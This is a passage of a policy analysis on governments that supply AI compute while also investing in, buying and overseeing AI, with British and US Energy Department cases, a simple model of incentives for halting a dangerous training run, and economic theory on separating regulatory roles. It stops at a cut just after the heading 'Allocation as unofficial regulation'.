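# When one government sells AI compute, buys AI and regulates it

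## The roles a government can hold in AI compute

Compute is the processing power, mostly specialised chips in data centres, used to train and run AI models. Governments have paid for large computers for decades, chiefly for weather forecasting, climate research and defence, and in the 2020s many began to build or rent machines for AI as well. The same governments often buy AI for their own offices, hold shares in AI companies, test models for dangers and write the rules developers must obey. These roles can conflict, most seriously when someone has to decide whether a model is too dangerous to continue with.

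Until July 2026, Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology held most of these roles. It funded the AI Research Resource, a network of supercomputers that includes Isambard-AI in Bristol. In April 2026 it launched Sovereign AI, a £500 million fund for British start-ups. The UK government's press release for the launch, *AI firms pioneering drug discovery, cheaper supercomputing and more get first backing*, names one company in which the fund was taking shares and six that were getting time on the supercomputers. Up to a million chip-hours were on offer to each start-up. With some of the six, the fund also agreed a right of first refusal, meaning the first chance to invest when the company next raises money. The University of Bristol's *Isambard-AI supercomputer powers £500m UK Sovereign AI fund* calls the recipients "portfolio companies". The department also housed the AI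 Security Institute, whose staff test new models for serious dangers. If they had found something alarming in a model from one of the six, their report would have gone to the minister whose department had funded the company's computing time and, in some cases, had the first chance to invest in it.

### What each role wants from the same decision

A government is a vendor when it supplies compute to others, whether it charges for it, subsidises it, shares it or gives it away. It is a customer when it buys AI models, AI services or compute for its own use, and an owner when it holds shares in, or controls, a company that supplies compute or AI. An evaluator is a body that tests models and reports on their dangers but may have no power to compel anyone. A regulator has legal power to make or enforce rules. The promoter is the part of government responsible for growing the national AI industry.

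Together, evaluators and regulators carry out safety oversight. They test AI systems for serious dangers, set limits, and can delay, restrict or stop the systems' development or use.

Suppose a start-up has a million chip-hours to train a model on a public supercomputer, enough to run a thousand chips day and night for six weeks. Four weeks in, testers find that the partly trained model already gives useful help with making a dangerous pathogen. Someone must then decide whether to stop the run.

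A government that provides free compute has a weaker motive to avoid halting a company's work than first appears. It loses no income from a halt, and if the queue is long, someone else can take the slot. But the official who allocated the machine chose this company over others and would like the choice to look good, and a halt may leave chips idle for a while.

A department that has planned a service around the model wants it finished, on time and at the agreed price. It also cares about defects because it will have to use the product, but mostly about those that would affect that use. For example, a chatbot that answers tax questions works just as well if the underlying model can also provide dangerous information about viruses.

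The manager of a state investment fund has more to lose, because news of a halt could badly cut the value of the fund's shares, particularly if the company is small and this model is its only product. But a large enough shareholding lets the government press the company directly, without waiting for a law. Ownership can therefore help or hinder safety, depending on how the owner uses its votes.

The promoter wants the company to grow and to stay in the country. A halt would set back those aims immediately, while an accident would set them back far more but might never happen, or might happen under a different minister.

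The evaluator wants to get the answer right and needs access to the model. If the company grants access voluntarily, the evaluator has to stay on reasonable terms with it. This pressure would exist even if governments owned no chips. The regulator wants a decision that the law supports and a court will uphold. Regulators can also be biased toward stopping too much, because people blame them for accidents they allowed but seldom notice when they delay a useful model.

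All of these people could be doing their jobs properly, and more scrupulous replacements would still disagree. It matters who makes the final decision and whether that person is also responsible for the fund, the machine or the growth figures.

Combining the roles has attractions, which the British launch advertised. Besides money and computer time, the UK government offered start-ups help with "early procurement opportunities", independent validation of their products and "routes into new approaches to regulation". The Chancellor's entrepreneurship adviser praised the scheme for "combining capital, compute and customers". A founder with eleven employees and no lawyer benefits from having a single point of contact for all five kinds of help. But the officials providing that help also want the company to get through regulation.

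### Why compute gives its supplier leverage

*Computing Commons*, a survey of public compute for the British research body the Ada Lovelace Institute, describes compute as a stack of hardware, software and infrastructure (Davies and Vipra, 2025). The hardware is mainly graphics processing units (GPUs). These chips were originally designed for video games, but they suit AI because they do many calculations at once. The software lets developers program the chips, and the infrastructure is the building, cabling, servers and cooling. Suppliers usually measure usage in GPU hours, where one GPU hour is one chip working for one hour.

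Compute is scarce. The British fund received over 200 applications for more than 67 million GPU hours in its first three months, according to Sovereign AI's *We're DOUBLING Compute Access for the UK's Most Ambitious AI Startups* (2026). Delivering 67 million hours in a year would take about 7,600 GPUs running continuously. The fund doubled the time available to start-ups in June 2026, but demand is so high that officials still have to choose which applicants go without.

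Compute is also easy to measure. Japan's AI Bridging Cloud Infrastructure, a supercomputer that a national research institute built in 2018, charges users in points, at an hourly rate that depends on the kind of computing. In 2025 a point cost ¥220, the smallest purchase was 1,000 points (about $1,400) and no research group could buy more than 600,000 in a year. An operator that bills this way knows who is running large jobs. A very large training run is some evidence that the resulting model may be powerful, though only testing can show what the model can do.

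A supplier can also refuse to provide compute, because the chips stay in a building where the operator controls the accounts. Code and research ideas are harder to withhold because people can quickly copy them and send them across borders. Start-ups that want British public compute must already pass due diligence, and Sovereign AI expects them to obey all applicable laws, including copyright law. The same checks could include a safety condition.

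This leverage depends on what a refused customer can do without public compute. The largest AI developers own their compute or rent it from commercial clouds, so they don't need public supercomputers. Davies and Vipra found that academics were still the main users of many public schemes and that most researchers and start-ups wanted only small clusters of GPUs. In most countries, then, a government that withholds public compute to enforce safety will be refusing people who were unlikely to build a frontier model (one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time) anyway. The leverage is much greater where state companies also own a large share of commercial capacity. Efficiency gains reduce it, because they let a refused customer do more with whatever compute it can get elsewhere. Davies and Vipra point to DeepSeek, a Chinese developer whose models matched leading ones of early 2025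 with a fraction of the usual compute.

Companies can also have leverage over the state. In *The Global Rise of Public AI* (2025), a comparison of national programmes for the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, Sitaraman and Parek warn that a government which relies on a few firms for its AI resources may find it harder to hold them to account. The British budget of October 2026 included an arrangement of roughly this kind. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced a new state laboratory for biological security with up to £200 million in model credits from OpenAI and Anthropic. The same package gave another £120 million of public money to the AI Security Institute, which tests those companies' models, and another £60 million to the Sovereign AI fund. It is much better for the credits to go to the laboratory than to the institute, but ministers now have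 a reason to want both companies to keep providing them.

### The forms that public compute takes

Most national research resources give compute away, so "vendor" here includes governments that charge nothing. In return, the government usually gets published research, economic growth or credit for having helped, rather than rent from AI companies.

Public compute is compute that a government owns, funds or subsidises and makes available to chosen users. Its oldest form is free research time, and its rules still reflect its origins in serving scientists. EuroHPC, the joint supercomputing programme of the European Union and its partner states, charges research projects nothing. Applicants typically compete on scientific merit. The government receives no fees or shares from researchers with free hours, so its conflict of interest as a vendor is slight and comes mostly from pride in the programme.

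Governments can bring in commercial users by subsidising compute time. By early 2025, India's IndiaAI programme had arranged access to more than 18,000 GPUs from ten private companies, which keep the machines and offer approved users a discount for three years. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Mapping global approaches to public compute* (2024) reports that Chinese cities hand out vouchers that cut the cost of compute for AI start-ups and researchers by 40 to 50 per cent. Singapore's national centre reserves 80 per cent of its capacity for publicly funded research and offers the rest to private users at higher prices and with lower priority.

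Some governments share capacity with private partners. The pilot of the US National AI Research Resource combined $30 million of federal money with $80 million in private contributions. Many of these contributions were in kind. Cloud companies gave computing time, while OpenAI and Anthropic gave access to their models. New York State spent $275 million on its Empire AI cluster, and universities and private partners added $125 million. A company can donate to the federal pilot and also be a likely subject of any future federal safety rule.

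The most obvious kind of government vendor is a state-owned enterprise, a company that a government owns or controls, that sells compute commercially. This is also the form in which the government's financial interest is clearest. Beijing Energy, which the city of Beijing owns, has launched a computing platform for researchers and start-ups. In the Gulf, companies with close ties to the state build data centres on a far larger scale. A government can also charge for compute without running a business. In Japan's points system, the operator is a research institute, and the price seems meant to ration the machine more than to earn a profit.

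In a newer arrangement, the government provides compute in exchange for a share in the company. Mario Draghi, a former president of the European Central Bank, proposed in his 2024 report on European competitiveness that public computing centres offer free capacity to firms that develop AI models in exchange for equity options, royalties or dividends. Davies and Vipra surveyed the field in early 2025 and found that few schemes used such terms. The British right of first refusal, which came fourteen months later, is a mild version. It places little burden on the start-up and gives taxpayers some chance of a return on compute that would otherwise be a gift. But it also makes the government a prospective shareholder, which it was not when it simply gave away research time.

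### Who holds which role

Sitaraman and Parek sort national programmes into four approaches. In outsourced provision, the government obtains compute or models from private firms by contract, subsidy or donation. In networked collaboration, the government pays, and universities and research institutes build and run the machines. In state-corporate fusion, the state acts through investment funds and companies it controls. A public option, like the Japanese machine, is a resource the government itself funds and operates alongside private ones.

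Davies and Vipra sort government provision of compute into four types by how the compute reaches its users: direct provision of general-purpose supercomputers, direct provision of machines built for AI, decentralised networks of smaller data centres, and market-based provision through vouchers and subsidies.

The two schemes sometimes classify the same programme differently. Sitaraman and Parek treat the American research resource as outsourced, because private firms supply so much of it, while Davies and Vipra count it as direct provision for AI, because researchers apply to a public programme and receive compute from it. Both descriptions are accurate, but Sitaraman and Parek's is probably more informative for safety oversight, since it shows whom the government depends on and what it owns. Neither scheme was designed to show where the regulator sits, and Sitaraman and Parek deliberately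 leave regulation out of their definition of public AI.

The table does so for eight governments. All eight also buy AI for their own use, generally through many agencies, so the customer role barely distinguishes them. Sitaraman and Parek have no chapter on South Korea or Saudi Arabia. Saudi Arabia fits fusion closely, because its sovereign wealth fund owns Humain, the national AI and data-centre company. South Korea combines public money with private operators and fits no single label. The British entries reach late 2026, but the others describe 2025 or the very start of 2026, and responsibilities may have moved between ministries since then.

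| Government and date | Approach | Supplies compute | Invests or holds shares | Tests or regulates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom, Nov 2026 | Networked | AI Research Resource | Sovereign AI fund; British Business Bank | AI Security Institute tests; no dedicated AI regulator |
| European Union, 2025 | Networked | EuroHPC | European Innovation Council Fund | AI Office, inside the European Commission, does both |
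| United States, 2025 | Outsourced, with some public options | National AI Research Resource pilot; Energy Department laboratories | Commerce Department, in the chipmaker Intel | Center for AI Standards and Innovation tests; no dedicated federal AI regulator |
| India, 2025 | Outsourced | IndiaAI, through private providers | IndiaAI start-up financing | IndiaAI Safety Institute tests; IT ministry regulates |
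| South Korea, Jan 2026 | Mixed | Science ministry, with private partners | National Growth Fund | AI Safety Institute tests; science ministry regulates |
| United Arab Emirates, 2025 | Fusion | G42 and foreign cloud companies | Mubadala, a state fund | AI ministry coordinates regulation |
| Saudi Arabia, 2025 | Fusion | Humain | Public Investment Fund | Data and AI Authority sets policy |
| China, 2025 | Fusion, with decentralised supply | City data centres and city-owned companies | State venture funds | Cyberspace Administration regulates |

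These roles overlap most completely in the Emirates. The chairman of G42, the leading Emirati AI company, is the country's national security adviser and the president's brother, and Sitaraman and Parek describe royal family members who invest in AI projects while heading agencies that can guide regulation. The roles also overlap in countries without state champions. South Korea's science ministry pays for public compute and administers the country's main AI law. The European Commission contributes to EuroHPC's supercomputers and enforces the rules for general-purpose AI models through its AI Office. The problem is different in Britain and the United States, where no dedicated AI regulator backs the national testing body, and worrying results go to ministers or officials with other goals.

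Britain has since rearranged its roles, though it did not cite this problem as the reason. In July 2026 the new prime minister, Andy Burnham, broke up the science and technology department. The AI Security Institute moved to the Cabinet Office, the department at the centre of government, along with AI strategy and responsibility for spreading AI through the public sector (Cabinet Office, *Machinery of Government changes*, 2026). *Government admits Burnham's Whitehall shake-up leaves tech policy in limbo* (Koopman, 2026) reports that AI growth, investment and infrastructure went to the business department. On paper, this puts some distance between the testers and the industry's promoters, but it also puts the testers in the same department as the government's leading advocate of buying AI. HM Treasury's *£100 million competition to back British AI companies to fix public services* (2026),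 announced jointly with the Cabinet Office, combines procurement and industrial promotion in one scheme.

The distance from the investors is not very great either. One AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, serves in both departments. When the Sovereign AI fund backed the chip designer Fractile in November, the Cabinet Office, the business department and the state-owned British Business Bank jointly announced the investment. The Cabinet Office's *Sovereign AI and British Business Bank invest in British firm* (2026) quotes Narayan praising the company. It is hard to tell from outside which department is now responsible for the fund.

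Sitaraman and Parek offer a serious argument for keeping some of these roles close together. They think a government that builds and runs its own AI resources learns how the technology works and can use that knowledge when it regulates, while one that outsources everything becomes worse at both buying and regulating AI. That seems right, since an inspector who has never seen a large training run is easy to fool. Sitaraman and Parek also expect outsourcing and state-corporate fusion to invite regulatory capture, in which the regulator comes to serve the companies it oversees. Both claims rest more on reasoning about incentives and skills than on measured changes in enforcement, so they don't show how large either effect is, or which is stronger when a single ministry has both the expertise and the shares.

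Some overlaps seem harmless. A weather service that lends spare computing hours to climate scientists has no stake in what an AI evaluator concludes about a chatbot. But a ministry that owns shares in a developer, supplies its chips, plans to buy its model and can overrule the people testing it has several reasons to care about the result. Most governments are somewhere between these two cases, and the practical question for them is which combinations of roles endanger safety oversight.

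## When the seller of compute must police its own customers

Several researchers want companies that rent out compute to help enforce AI safety rules, much as banks help enforce rules against money laundering, because a supplier can see how large each job is. They mostly had companies such as Amazon and Microsoft in mind. When a government owns the compute, it must police customers it signed up itself.

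### What a compute provider can check

Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024), in *Governing Through the Cloud*, give compute providers four tasks: securing, record keeping, verifying and enforcing.

Securing covers guards, firewalls and access controls, in large part to stop people from stealing models. A good provider and a careful customer can probably keep out opportunistic thieves, but almost certainly not a state-backed hacking group.

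Record keeping is the easiest task because providers already do it for billing. After an accident, the same records would help an investigator trace the model to its developer.

Verifying takes more work, and it begins with a duty to "know your customer". Banks must find out who really owns an account before they move large sums through it. A compute provider would likewise find out who really owns any customer that wants enough chips to train a frontier model, and it might commission an intelligence report on the owners of the riskiest customers.

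The provider can estimate an upper limit on how much computing a customer has done by multiplying the number of chips by their speed and the hours of use. Heim and colleagues estimate that a run of 10²⁶ operations, the size at which a 2023 American executive order required developers to report, would need about 60,000 Nvidia H100 chips for 90 days. Very few customers rent that much, so a provider could check those few closely and leave everyone else alone.

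Providers can often tell what kind of work the chips are doing, too. A big training run keeps tens of thousands of chips busy at a fairly constant rate, with regular traffic between them and little to the outside internet. Classifiers trained on records from an MIT computing cluster distinguished AI workloads with 95 per cent accuracy across ten model designs. Even a 5 per cent error rate may be too high if each mistake could get an innocent customer reported to a regulator. Heim and colleagues suggest that providers ask customers to declare what they are doing, then compare the declaration with the machine's records and follow up doubtful cases by hand.

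A provider can't learn from any of this what data went into the model or how it did on a safety test. Providers don't normally read their customers' code and data. Confidential computing would let a customer prove one fact about a job while hiding the rest, but it isn't ready for large training runs. An evaluator with access to the model still has to judge how dangerous it is.

A provider can easily enforce rules on a customer by closing the whole account, which providers do routinely. It cannot yet block one dangerous model while the customer's other work continues without looking at the code or data.

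Research from 2026 mostly confirms this picture but is more pessimistic about customers who cheat. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) assessed twenty ways to govern AI through its hardware and rated billing records and account closures as usable now. A single provider can easily check identities, but a customer it refuses can split the job among several others or go abroad. Nobody had systematically tested the classifiers against customers who disguise their work. Start-ups had already trained models of up to ten billion parameters on chips on different continents, connected at ordinary internet speeds. Chips that count their own operations and resist tampering would help, but Ansari cites an estimate that they would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread.

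A developer can also do more of the computing after training. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) gives the example of an ability that needs 10²⁶ operations of training if the model answers in one pass, but perhaps only 10²⁴ if it can work through each question many times. A threshold for training runs would miss the model trained with less compute. Identity checks are also harder after training, because the provider receives many small automated requests instead of one large booking.

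The United States has retreated from making compute providers police their customers. The 2023 executive order led to proposed rules that would have American providers identify their foreign customers and report those customers' very large training runs. The order left domestic developers to report their own. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

### When the provider is a government

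Suppose a start-up rents 3,000 chips and declares that it is adapting an existing model for chemistry. Two weeks later, the power and network records look like those of a model being trained from scratch. Under the kind of scheme that Heim and colleagues propose, an engineer at a commercial cloud company would flag the mismatch, and the company would ask the customer to explain and report a poor explanation to the regulator. The company would much rather keep the customer, but the regulator could inspect its logs and withdraw its licence if it failed to report.

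On a public supercomputer, the office that vetted a start-up may also have recruited it. An engineer who notices that the start-up's run doesn't match what was approved works for the laboratory that operates the machine, and the laboratory reports to the department that funds it. If that department is also responsible for AI safety, nobody outside it has to be told about the mismatch, and only the people who approved the run, or their colleagues, could order it stopped.

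Both the public and the commercial provider have a reason to overlook misconduct by their customers, and the commercial provider's may be stronger. But the public provider has no outsider checking how it polices them. Heim and colleagues thought providers would need such oversight, and suggested spot checks and perhaps licences. They worried most about providers with close financial ties to a developer, such as Microsoft with OpenAI, because both sides profit from fast progress and have "unusually strong incentives to collude on false reporting". Their remedies included outside scrutiny, a whistleblower scheme and rules to keep provider and customer sufficiently independent. A government with first refusal on a start-up's shares has a similar tie to its customer, and it would be licensing itself as a provider.

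Heim and colleagues wanted the US Commerce Department to handle both the AI industry's opportunities and its risks, so that controls on AI would be proportionate. They did not propose that the department also sell compute. But if a shared interest in growth can distort a cloud company's reports, it can probably distort a ministry's judgement too.

Outsiders can't easily make up for this with technology, because a government that owns the computers also controls the tools that measure their use. Ansari examined twenty ways to govern finished models and found none adequate against a highly capable state that runs the model itself.

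### A small model of the decision to stop

Let D be the expected harm from letting a run continue, meaning the chance of an accident multiplied by the damage it would do. Let C be the cost of stopping, which includes the wasted work, the delay to a useful product and any idle chips. A regulator concerned only with safety still has to count C, or it would stop everything. It stops the run when

D > C.

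Now give the decision to a body that also earns revenue R from the customer and cares about that revenue with weight w. A weight of 0 means that it ignores its own income, and a weight of 1 means that a pound of income matters as much to it as a pound of harm. It stops the run only when

D > C + wR.

Suppose, for illustration, that C = £10 million, R = £40 million and w = 0.5. The regulator stops runs with an expected harm above £10 million, while the seller stops them only above £30 million. A run with a 1 per cent chance of causing £2 billion of damage has an expected harm of £20 million, so the regulator would stop it and the seller would let it finish.

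The regulator is right to leave out the seller's lost revenue, R. The fee only moves money from the customer to the state, and C already includes the value of the work that a halt would destroy, so adding R would count part of the same loss twice.

So far we have assumed that both bodies know D. In practice somebody has to find it out, and the seller's bias probably does more damage at that stage. Suppose nine runs in ten are harmless and the tenth has an expected harm of 25. Before anyone checks, the average is 2.5, so neither body would stop a run. A regulator that checks can stop the dangerous run and save 15 (25 minus the cost of stopping), or 1.5 per run on average, so it should be willing to spend up to 1.5 on each check. The seller wouldn't stop a run with an expected harm of 25 anyway, so a check is worth nothing to it. Someone who later went through the seller's files would find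 no overruled warnings, because nobody would have looked for dangerous runs.

The same body can also be too strict if it regulates private data centres that compete with its own. Suppose that halting a run at a private data centre gives the regulator a one-in-four chance of winning a customer worth 40, an expected gain of 10. With the same weight of 0.5, its threshold for the rival falls from 10 to 5. It would then stop a run with a harm of 8 in the private data centre while allowing one with a harm of 20 in its own. The regulator can win the customer only if the run can resume on the public machine, for instance because the regulator objected to the rival's security but not to the model.

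Much public compute is free, so there may be no R. In that case, R can be replaced in the model by whatever else officials would lose from a halt, such as meeting a target for hours in use or start-ups helped, or the credit a minister expects from a national success. If other users are waiting, officials can still meet the target for hours in use, but the queue doesn't help a minister who is already publicly associated with the founders. These losses have no market price, but an official who weighs them against harm is applying the same rule as the seller.

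Fear of blame for accidents has the opposite effect. If it makes officials give D three times its weight, the seller with the invented figures stops when 3D is above 30, which is the safety regulator's rule. But two biases are unlikely to cancel exactly.

Whether the problem justifies a reorganisation depends on the size of wR, which nobody seems to have measured for a compute provider. At w = 0.05, the threshold rises only from 10 to 12, which would hardly justify one.

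### Where the weight comes from

A manager can care about safety and still act on a high w. Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom (1991) explained why in *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses*. They considered an employee with several tasks, only some of which the employer can measure. If the tasks compete for the employee's attention, rewarding measured results draws effort away from the unmeasured work.

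Suppose a manager both sells compute and checks customers. Let S be the value of an extra unit of selling, V the value of an extra unit of checking, and k the amount of checking the manager drops for each extra unit of selling. If nobody can measure the checking, the best sales bonus is proportional to S − kV. With the invented values S = 4, V = 10 and k = 0.5, S − kV is −1, so the employer should pay no sales bonus and would even gain by penalising sales.

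The result assumes that the employee dislikes risk, that pay rises in a straight line with measured results, and that the employee will do some work without a bonus. The last assumption matters most here, because removing the sales bonus does no good if nobody checks customers unless paid to. The tasks also have to compete. If they help each other, k is negative, and rewarding sales also improves checking. That is probably true of record keeping, since the meter that produces an accurate bill also produces accurate evidence, but it is much less likely to be true of closing a good customer's account. A public provider seeking revenue may therefore keep excellent records but be reluctant to act on them. Holmström and Milgrom also found that an employer can do better by putting the easily measured tasks in one job and the others in another, which supports giving the checks to staff without a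 sales target.

Civil servants seldom receive bonuses, but hard work can help their careers. *The Economics of Career Concerns, Part II* (Dewatripont, Jewitt and Tirole, 1999) models officials who work hard in order to look talented. In the simplest version, an official has one general talent, outsiders judge it from results that also depend on luck, and all the official's tasks draw on the same stock of effort. When talent and luck vary equally, an extra unit of effort raises outsiders' estimate of the official's talent by half a unit if there is one task, a third of a unit if there are two and a quarter if there are three. Each additional task therefore weakens the motive to work, and total effort falls. Vague missions weaken the motive further, because outsiders who don't know what an agency was trying to do can't learn much about its officials' talent from its results.

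This failure differs from the one in the decision model. The argument here predicts that an agency with several missions will be slack, but not that it will put sales ahead of safety. It also leaves out officials who care about the work for its own sake, and safety offices presumably attract more of them than most offices do.

Jean-Jacques Laffont and David Martimort (1999), in *Separation of Regulators Against Collusive Behavior*, argue that two regulators can be harder to corrupt than one. In their model, a company has two secrets, and a regulator who uncovers them can hide the evidence in return for a favour. A single regulator with both pieces of evidence can offer the company a lot by hiding them. If each of two regulators has one piece and doesn't know what the other has found, secret deals are worth less, and the public can spend less to keep the regulators honest. The argument assumes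 that regulators can conceal evidence but can't forge it, and that they don't collude with each other. If they are honest anyway, the split has no benefit.

For compute, this would mean giving the usage records to one body and the safety test results to another, so that a company that wanted to hide a dangerous run would have to persuade both. The comparison is imperfect because a state seller needs no bribe. It receives R openly, as a fee, and would want the run to continue even if the customer offered nothing else. Dividing oversight between two bodies does little about that incentive unless at least one of them has no share in the revenue.

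All three results are deduced from assumptions, and none gives the size of the effect in a real agency. They add to the decision model an explanation of how decent officials could reach its bad outcome.

### The Energy Department's shared machines

The US Department of Energy, which also oversees the safety of many of its own nuclear sites, has long bought supercomputers and given scientists time on them. In October 2025 it began to share new ones with the companies that supply them. The department's *Energy Department Announces New Public-Private Partnership Model, Two Supercomputers* (2025) covers two machines at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee. The department is buying Discovery, due in 2028, in the ordinary way, but it and the chipmaker AMD are investing jointly in Lux and sharing its computing power.

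It isn't clear how much each party is paying. The department gave a combined figure for Lux and Discovery of over $1 billion in public and private investment. Two news outlets, both relying on the same Reuters report, described the deal differently. SiliconANGLE (2025) described a mix of public and private funding, whereas Tom's Hardware's *U.S. Department of Energy and AMD cut a $1 billion deal* said the companies would pay for the hardware and software and the laboratory would host the machines. Glenn Lockwood, who keeps public notes on supercomputers, understands that AMD will buy time on Lux at roughly cost.

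Oracle's role is also unclear. Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *ORNL, AMD and HPE to deliver DOE's newest AI supercomputers* (2025) described Lux as using Oracle's cloud, but Lockwood found that references to Oracle had disappeared by early 2026.

The Oak Ridge Leadership Computing Facility (OLCF) runs Lux for the department and measures its capacity in node-hours. Lux has more than 500 nodes, each a computer with eight AI chips. Half of the 3.5 million node-hours available each year go to the Genesis Mission, the government's programme for AI in science. The other half is for sale, and buyers can keep their results private. AMD uses some of it for development and testing and offers some to new partners of its own. It has also invited researchers with funded projects to bring it their problems, to identify work suitable for Lux. AMD is an investor in Lux, supplies its chips, uses the machine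 and recruits other users.

Buyers must buy at least 175,000 node-hours over six months. Ten purchases of that size would fill the paid half for a year, so each customer accounts for at least a tenth of it. Turning one customer away is expensive if no one else is waiting to buy the hours. In the decision model, R is large for every Lux customer.

These purchases are also big enough to matter for safety. A minimum purchase would provide roughly 8 × 10²⁴ operations if the customer trained a model at a third of the chips' advertised speed for 8-bit arithmetic. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses a systemic risk, and two minimum purchases would exceed that threshold. By late 2026 such a model would be well behind the frontier, but it could still be worrying if its developer had specialised it in, say, designing viruses.

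The checks on industrial users at Oak Ridge mostly concern export controls. Under OLCF's *Industry PI Agreement* (2024), the person leading a company's project certifies that they have reviewed the export rules and promises to report violations to the facility's help desk. A 2013 version also required users to keep to the approved project and report any change in its scope, so that the laboratory could reassess it under the export rules. It barred applicants from five countries. OLCF forbids malicious software, and its export control office must approve controlled codes before anyone with a sensitive-data agreement runs them. The 2024 agreement predates Lux, whose paying customers may have to sign a stricter one.

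Other public machines have similar rules. The *Appropriate Use Policy* of NLR, another of the department's laboratories, excludes people and companies under American sanctions. The *Acceptable Use Policy* of ACCESS, a network of research computers, makes project leaders responsible for vetting their own teams.

These rules are a fair start on knowing the customer. They cover who users are, where they come from and whether their code is legally sensitive. An American company with its paperwork in order could satisfy them all and still train a hazardous model. OLCF lists the security controls that protect data on Lux but mentions no test of what customers' models can do. The people best placed to notice an unusual run work for UT-Battelle, the contractor that manages the laboratory for the department.

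They would also depend on the software that schedules jobs and records who ran what. Lux uses Slurm for some of this work, a widely used program whose main developer, SchedMD, now belongs to Nvidia. In April 2026 the Senate Banking Committee (2026) published a letter about the purchase, warning the energy and defence secretaries that Nvidia could use its control of both chips and software to squeeze out competitors. Competition aside, a government that wants its providers to keep reliable records has some interest in who maintains the recording software.

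The department plans to build two larger machines with Nvidia and Oracle at Argonne National Laboratory in Illinois. The laboratory's *Argonne expands nation's AI infrastructure with powerful new supercomputers and public-private partnerships* lists 10,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips for Equinox, with delivery expected in 2026, and 100,000 for Solstice. Scientists are to train "new frontier models" on them for open science. Solstice would have far more chips than the 60,000 that Heim and colleagues thought necessary for a run of 10²⁶ operations, and the chips are a newer generation.

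Much less is public about the terms. Argonne National Laboratory announced shared investment and shared computing power without saying how the partners would divide either, what outside users would pay or who would check their work. Supply Chain Connect's *NVIDIA & Oracle Team Up to Build AI Supercomputer* adds only Nvidia's remark that the model for Solstice includes "industry investments and use cases". If the companies' share resembles AMD's half of Lux, private developers could train very large models in a federal laboratory. The department would then be host and co-investor, as well as the first authority to learn that something was wrong.

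### Why a public provider might police better

There is a good case for trusting a public provider more than a commercial one. A cloud company answers to shareholders, so its w is unlikely to be small. A public laboratory with a fixed budget and scientists waiting to use its computers may lose almost nothing by ending a run, and its threshold would then be close to the safety regulator's.

A government that sells compute can also police its customers without a new law, because it can set conditions of use on its own machine and suspend the account of any user who breaks them. It may have less power over private providers. Heim and colleagues found in 2024 that the American government had no explicit power to make a provider stop a foreign customer from training a frontier model that someone might misuse later. Its powers were even weaker for models developed at home.

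Public providers can also see more than commercial clouds can. NERSC, the Energy Department's computing centre in Berkeley, doesn't allow proprietary results, and funding agencies and other government bodies may review how people use its machines. No commercial cloud could impose such terms and keep its customers. Applicants for free research time normally have to explain their projects in advance, so staff can compare those explanations with the machine's records.

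These advantages belong mainly to machines that are free to use for open research. The paid half of Lux exists partly for customers who want to keep their results private, so to sell them time, the department accepts seeing less of their work. Even if it charges no more than cost, it has a reason to please AMD that matters more than any one customer's fee. The energy secretary, Chris Wright, called Lux "the first example" of a new approach to partnerships, and the department will need companies to invest in the next machine. Cutting off a customer that AMD had brought in could put that investment at risk.

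The power to suspend a customer's access is also useless until the provider learns of a reason to use it. Oak Ridge could suspend a company's account immediately, but under its 2024 agreement it relies heavily on the company to report its own violations to the help desk.

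## Who gets compute from a national research resource

The paid half of Lux goes to whoever can afford the minimum purchase. Most national research resources are free, so they get more applicants than they can serve, and officials have to decide who gets time on the computer and how much. Through this process, called allocation, officials influence which models people build long before anyone checks how a customer is using the machine. In Britain, they may also influence how much computing the government's own safety testers get.

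### From call to withdrawal

Britain allocates compute on its AI Research Resource (AIRR) in several ways. UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the main public funder of British research, has run calls for applications to use it with the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which Burnham broke up in July 2026.

In a call, officials announce how many hours are on offer, what sort of work they want and when applications close. The UK government's *Cloud access call*, for credits with commercial cloud providers, was open for only a week from 17 July 2026. A much larger call in the same year, UKRI's *AIRR compute opportunity*, offers between 50,000 and 1.4 million GPU hours on Isambard-AI over six or twelve months. The upper limit happens to be the same number of chip-hours as the smallest purchase on Lux, though Isambard-AI's chips are slower. At a third of their advertised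 8-bit speed, Isambard-AI's chips would perform about 3 × 10²⁴ operations in 1.4 million GPU hours, about a third of the amount at which EU law presumes a systemic risk.

UKRI then checks eligibility. Universities, companies, charities and public bodies can all apply, but an academic project needs a leader of at least lecturer rank. The UK government also requires AIRR projects to take place in Britain and aim to produce benefits there.

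Applicants to the 2026 call score each other's applications. Each applicant reviews up to five, and UKRI rejects the application of anyone who misses the review deadline. Reviewers score applications from a different pool, so they can't improve their own chances by marking down a rival. UKRI then sorts the applications into three tiers. The top tier has priority for compute hours, and a partial lottery can decide which middle-tier applications get the remaining hours. A joint team from UKRI and DSIT makes the final decision.

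Officials appointed an independent panel of scientists and computing experts for the UK government's *AIRR Compute Opportunity* (2025), a call aimed at scientific research. The smallest awards, for first-time users and tests of code, get only a light review by one member of the joint team, according to UKRI guidance.

| Route | GPU hours per project | Who assesses or chooses |
|---|---|---|
| Gateway, for first-time users and tests | Up to 10,000 | One member of the UKRI and DSIT team |
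| AI for Science, 2025 | 200,000 to 1,000,000 | Independent panel assesses |
| AI open access, 2026 | 50,000 to 1,400,000 | Other applicants score; UKRI and DSIT decide |
| Sovereign AI fund | Up to 1,000,000 | The fund |
| AI Security Institute | No known figure | The Institute |

Successful applicants to UKRI receive an offer letter and accept its terms by logging in. Companies must also pay part of the project's cost, because free compute counts as a subsidy. Under the Gateway rules, compute can make up at most 70 per cent of a small company's eligible costs for industrial research, but only 25 per cent of a large company's eligible costs for developing a product. If 10,000 hours of compute are worth £20,000, the small company must spend about £8,600 of its own money and the large one £60,000.

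The grant terms in Isambard's *Schedule 1* allow UKRI to publish details of awards and to share information for Researchfish, an online system in which researchers record the results of their grants. Outsiders can request more under freedom of information law, subject to exemptions. This reporting helps to account for public money, but officials would learn from it about a dangerous model only if the researchers chose to describe one.

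UKRI and DSIT can pause a project to make room for urgent national work, and UKRI can also withdraw an award. In UKRI's *Meeting terms and conditions for funding*, the agency and its research councils reserve the right to end grants at any time. A regulator would normally need a legal ground to stop the same project.

### Allocation as unofficial regulation

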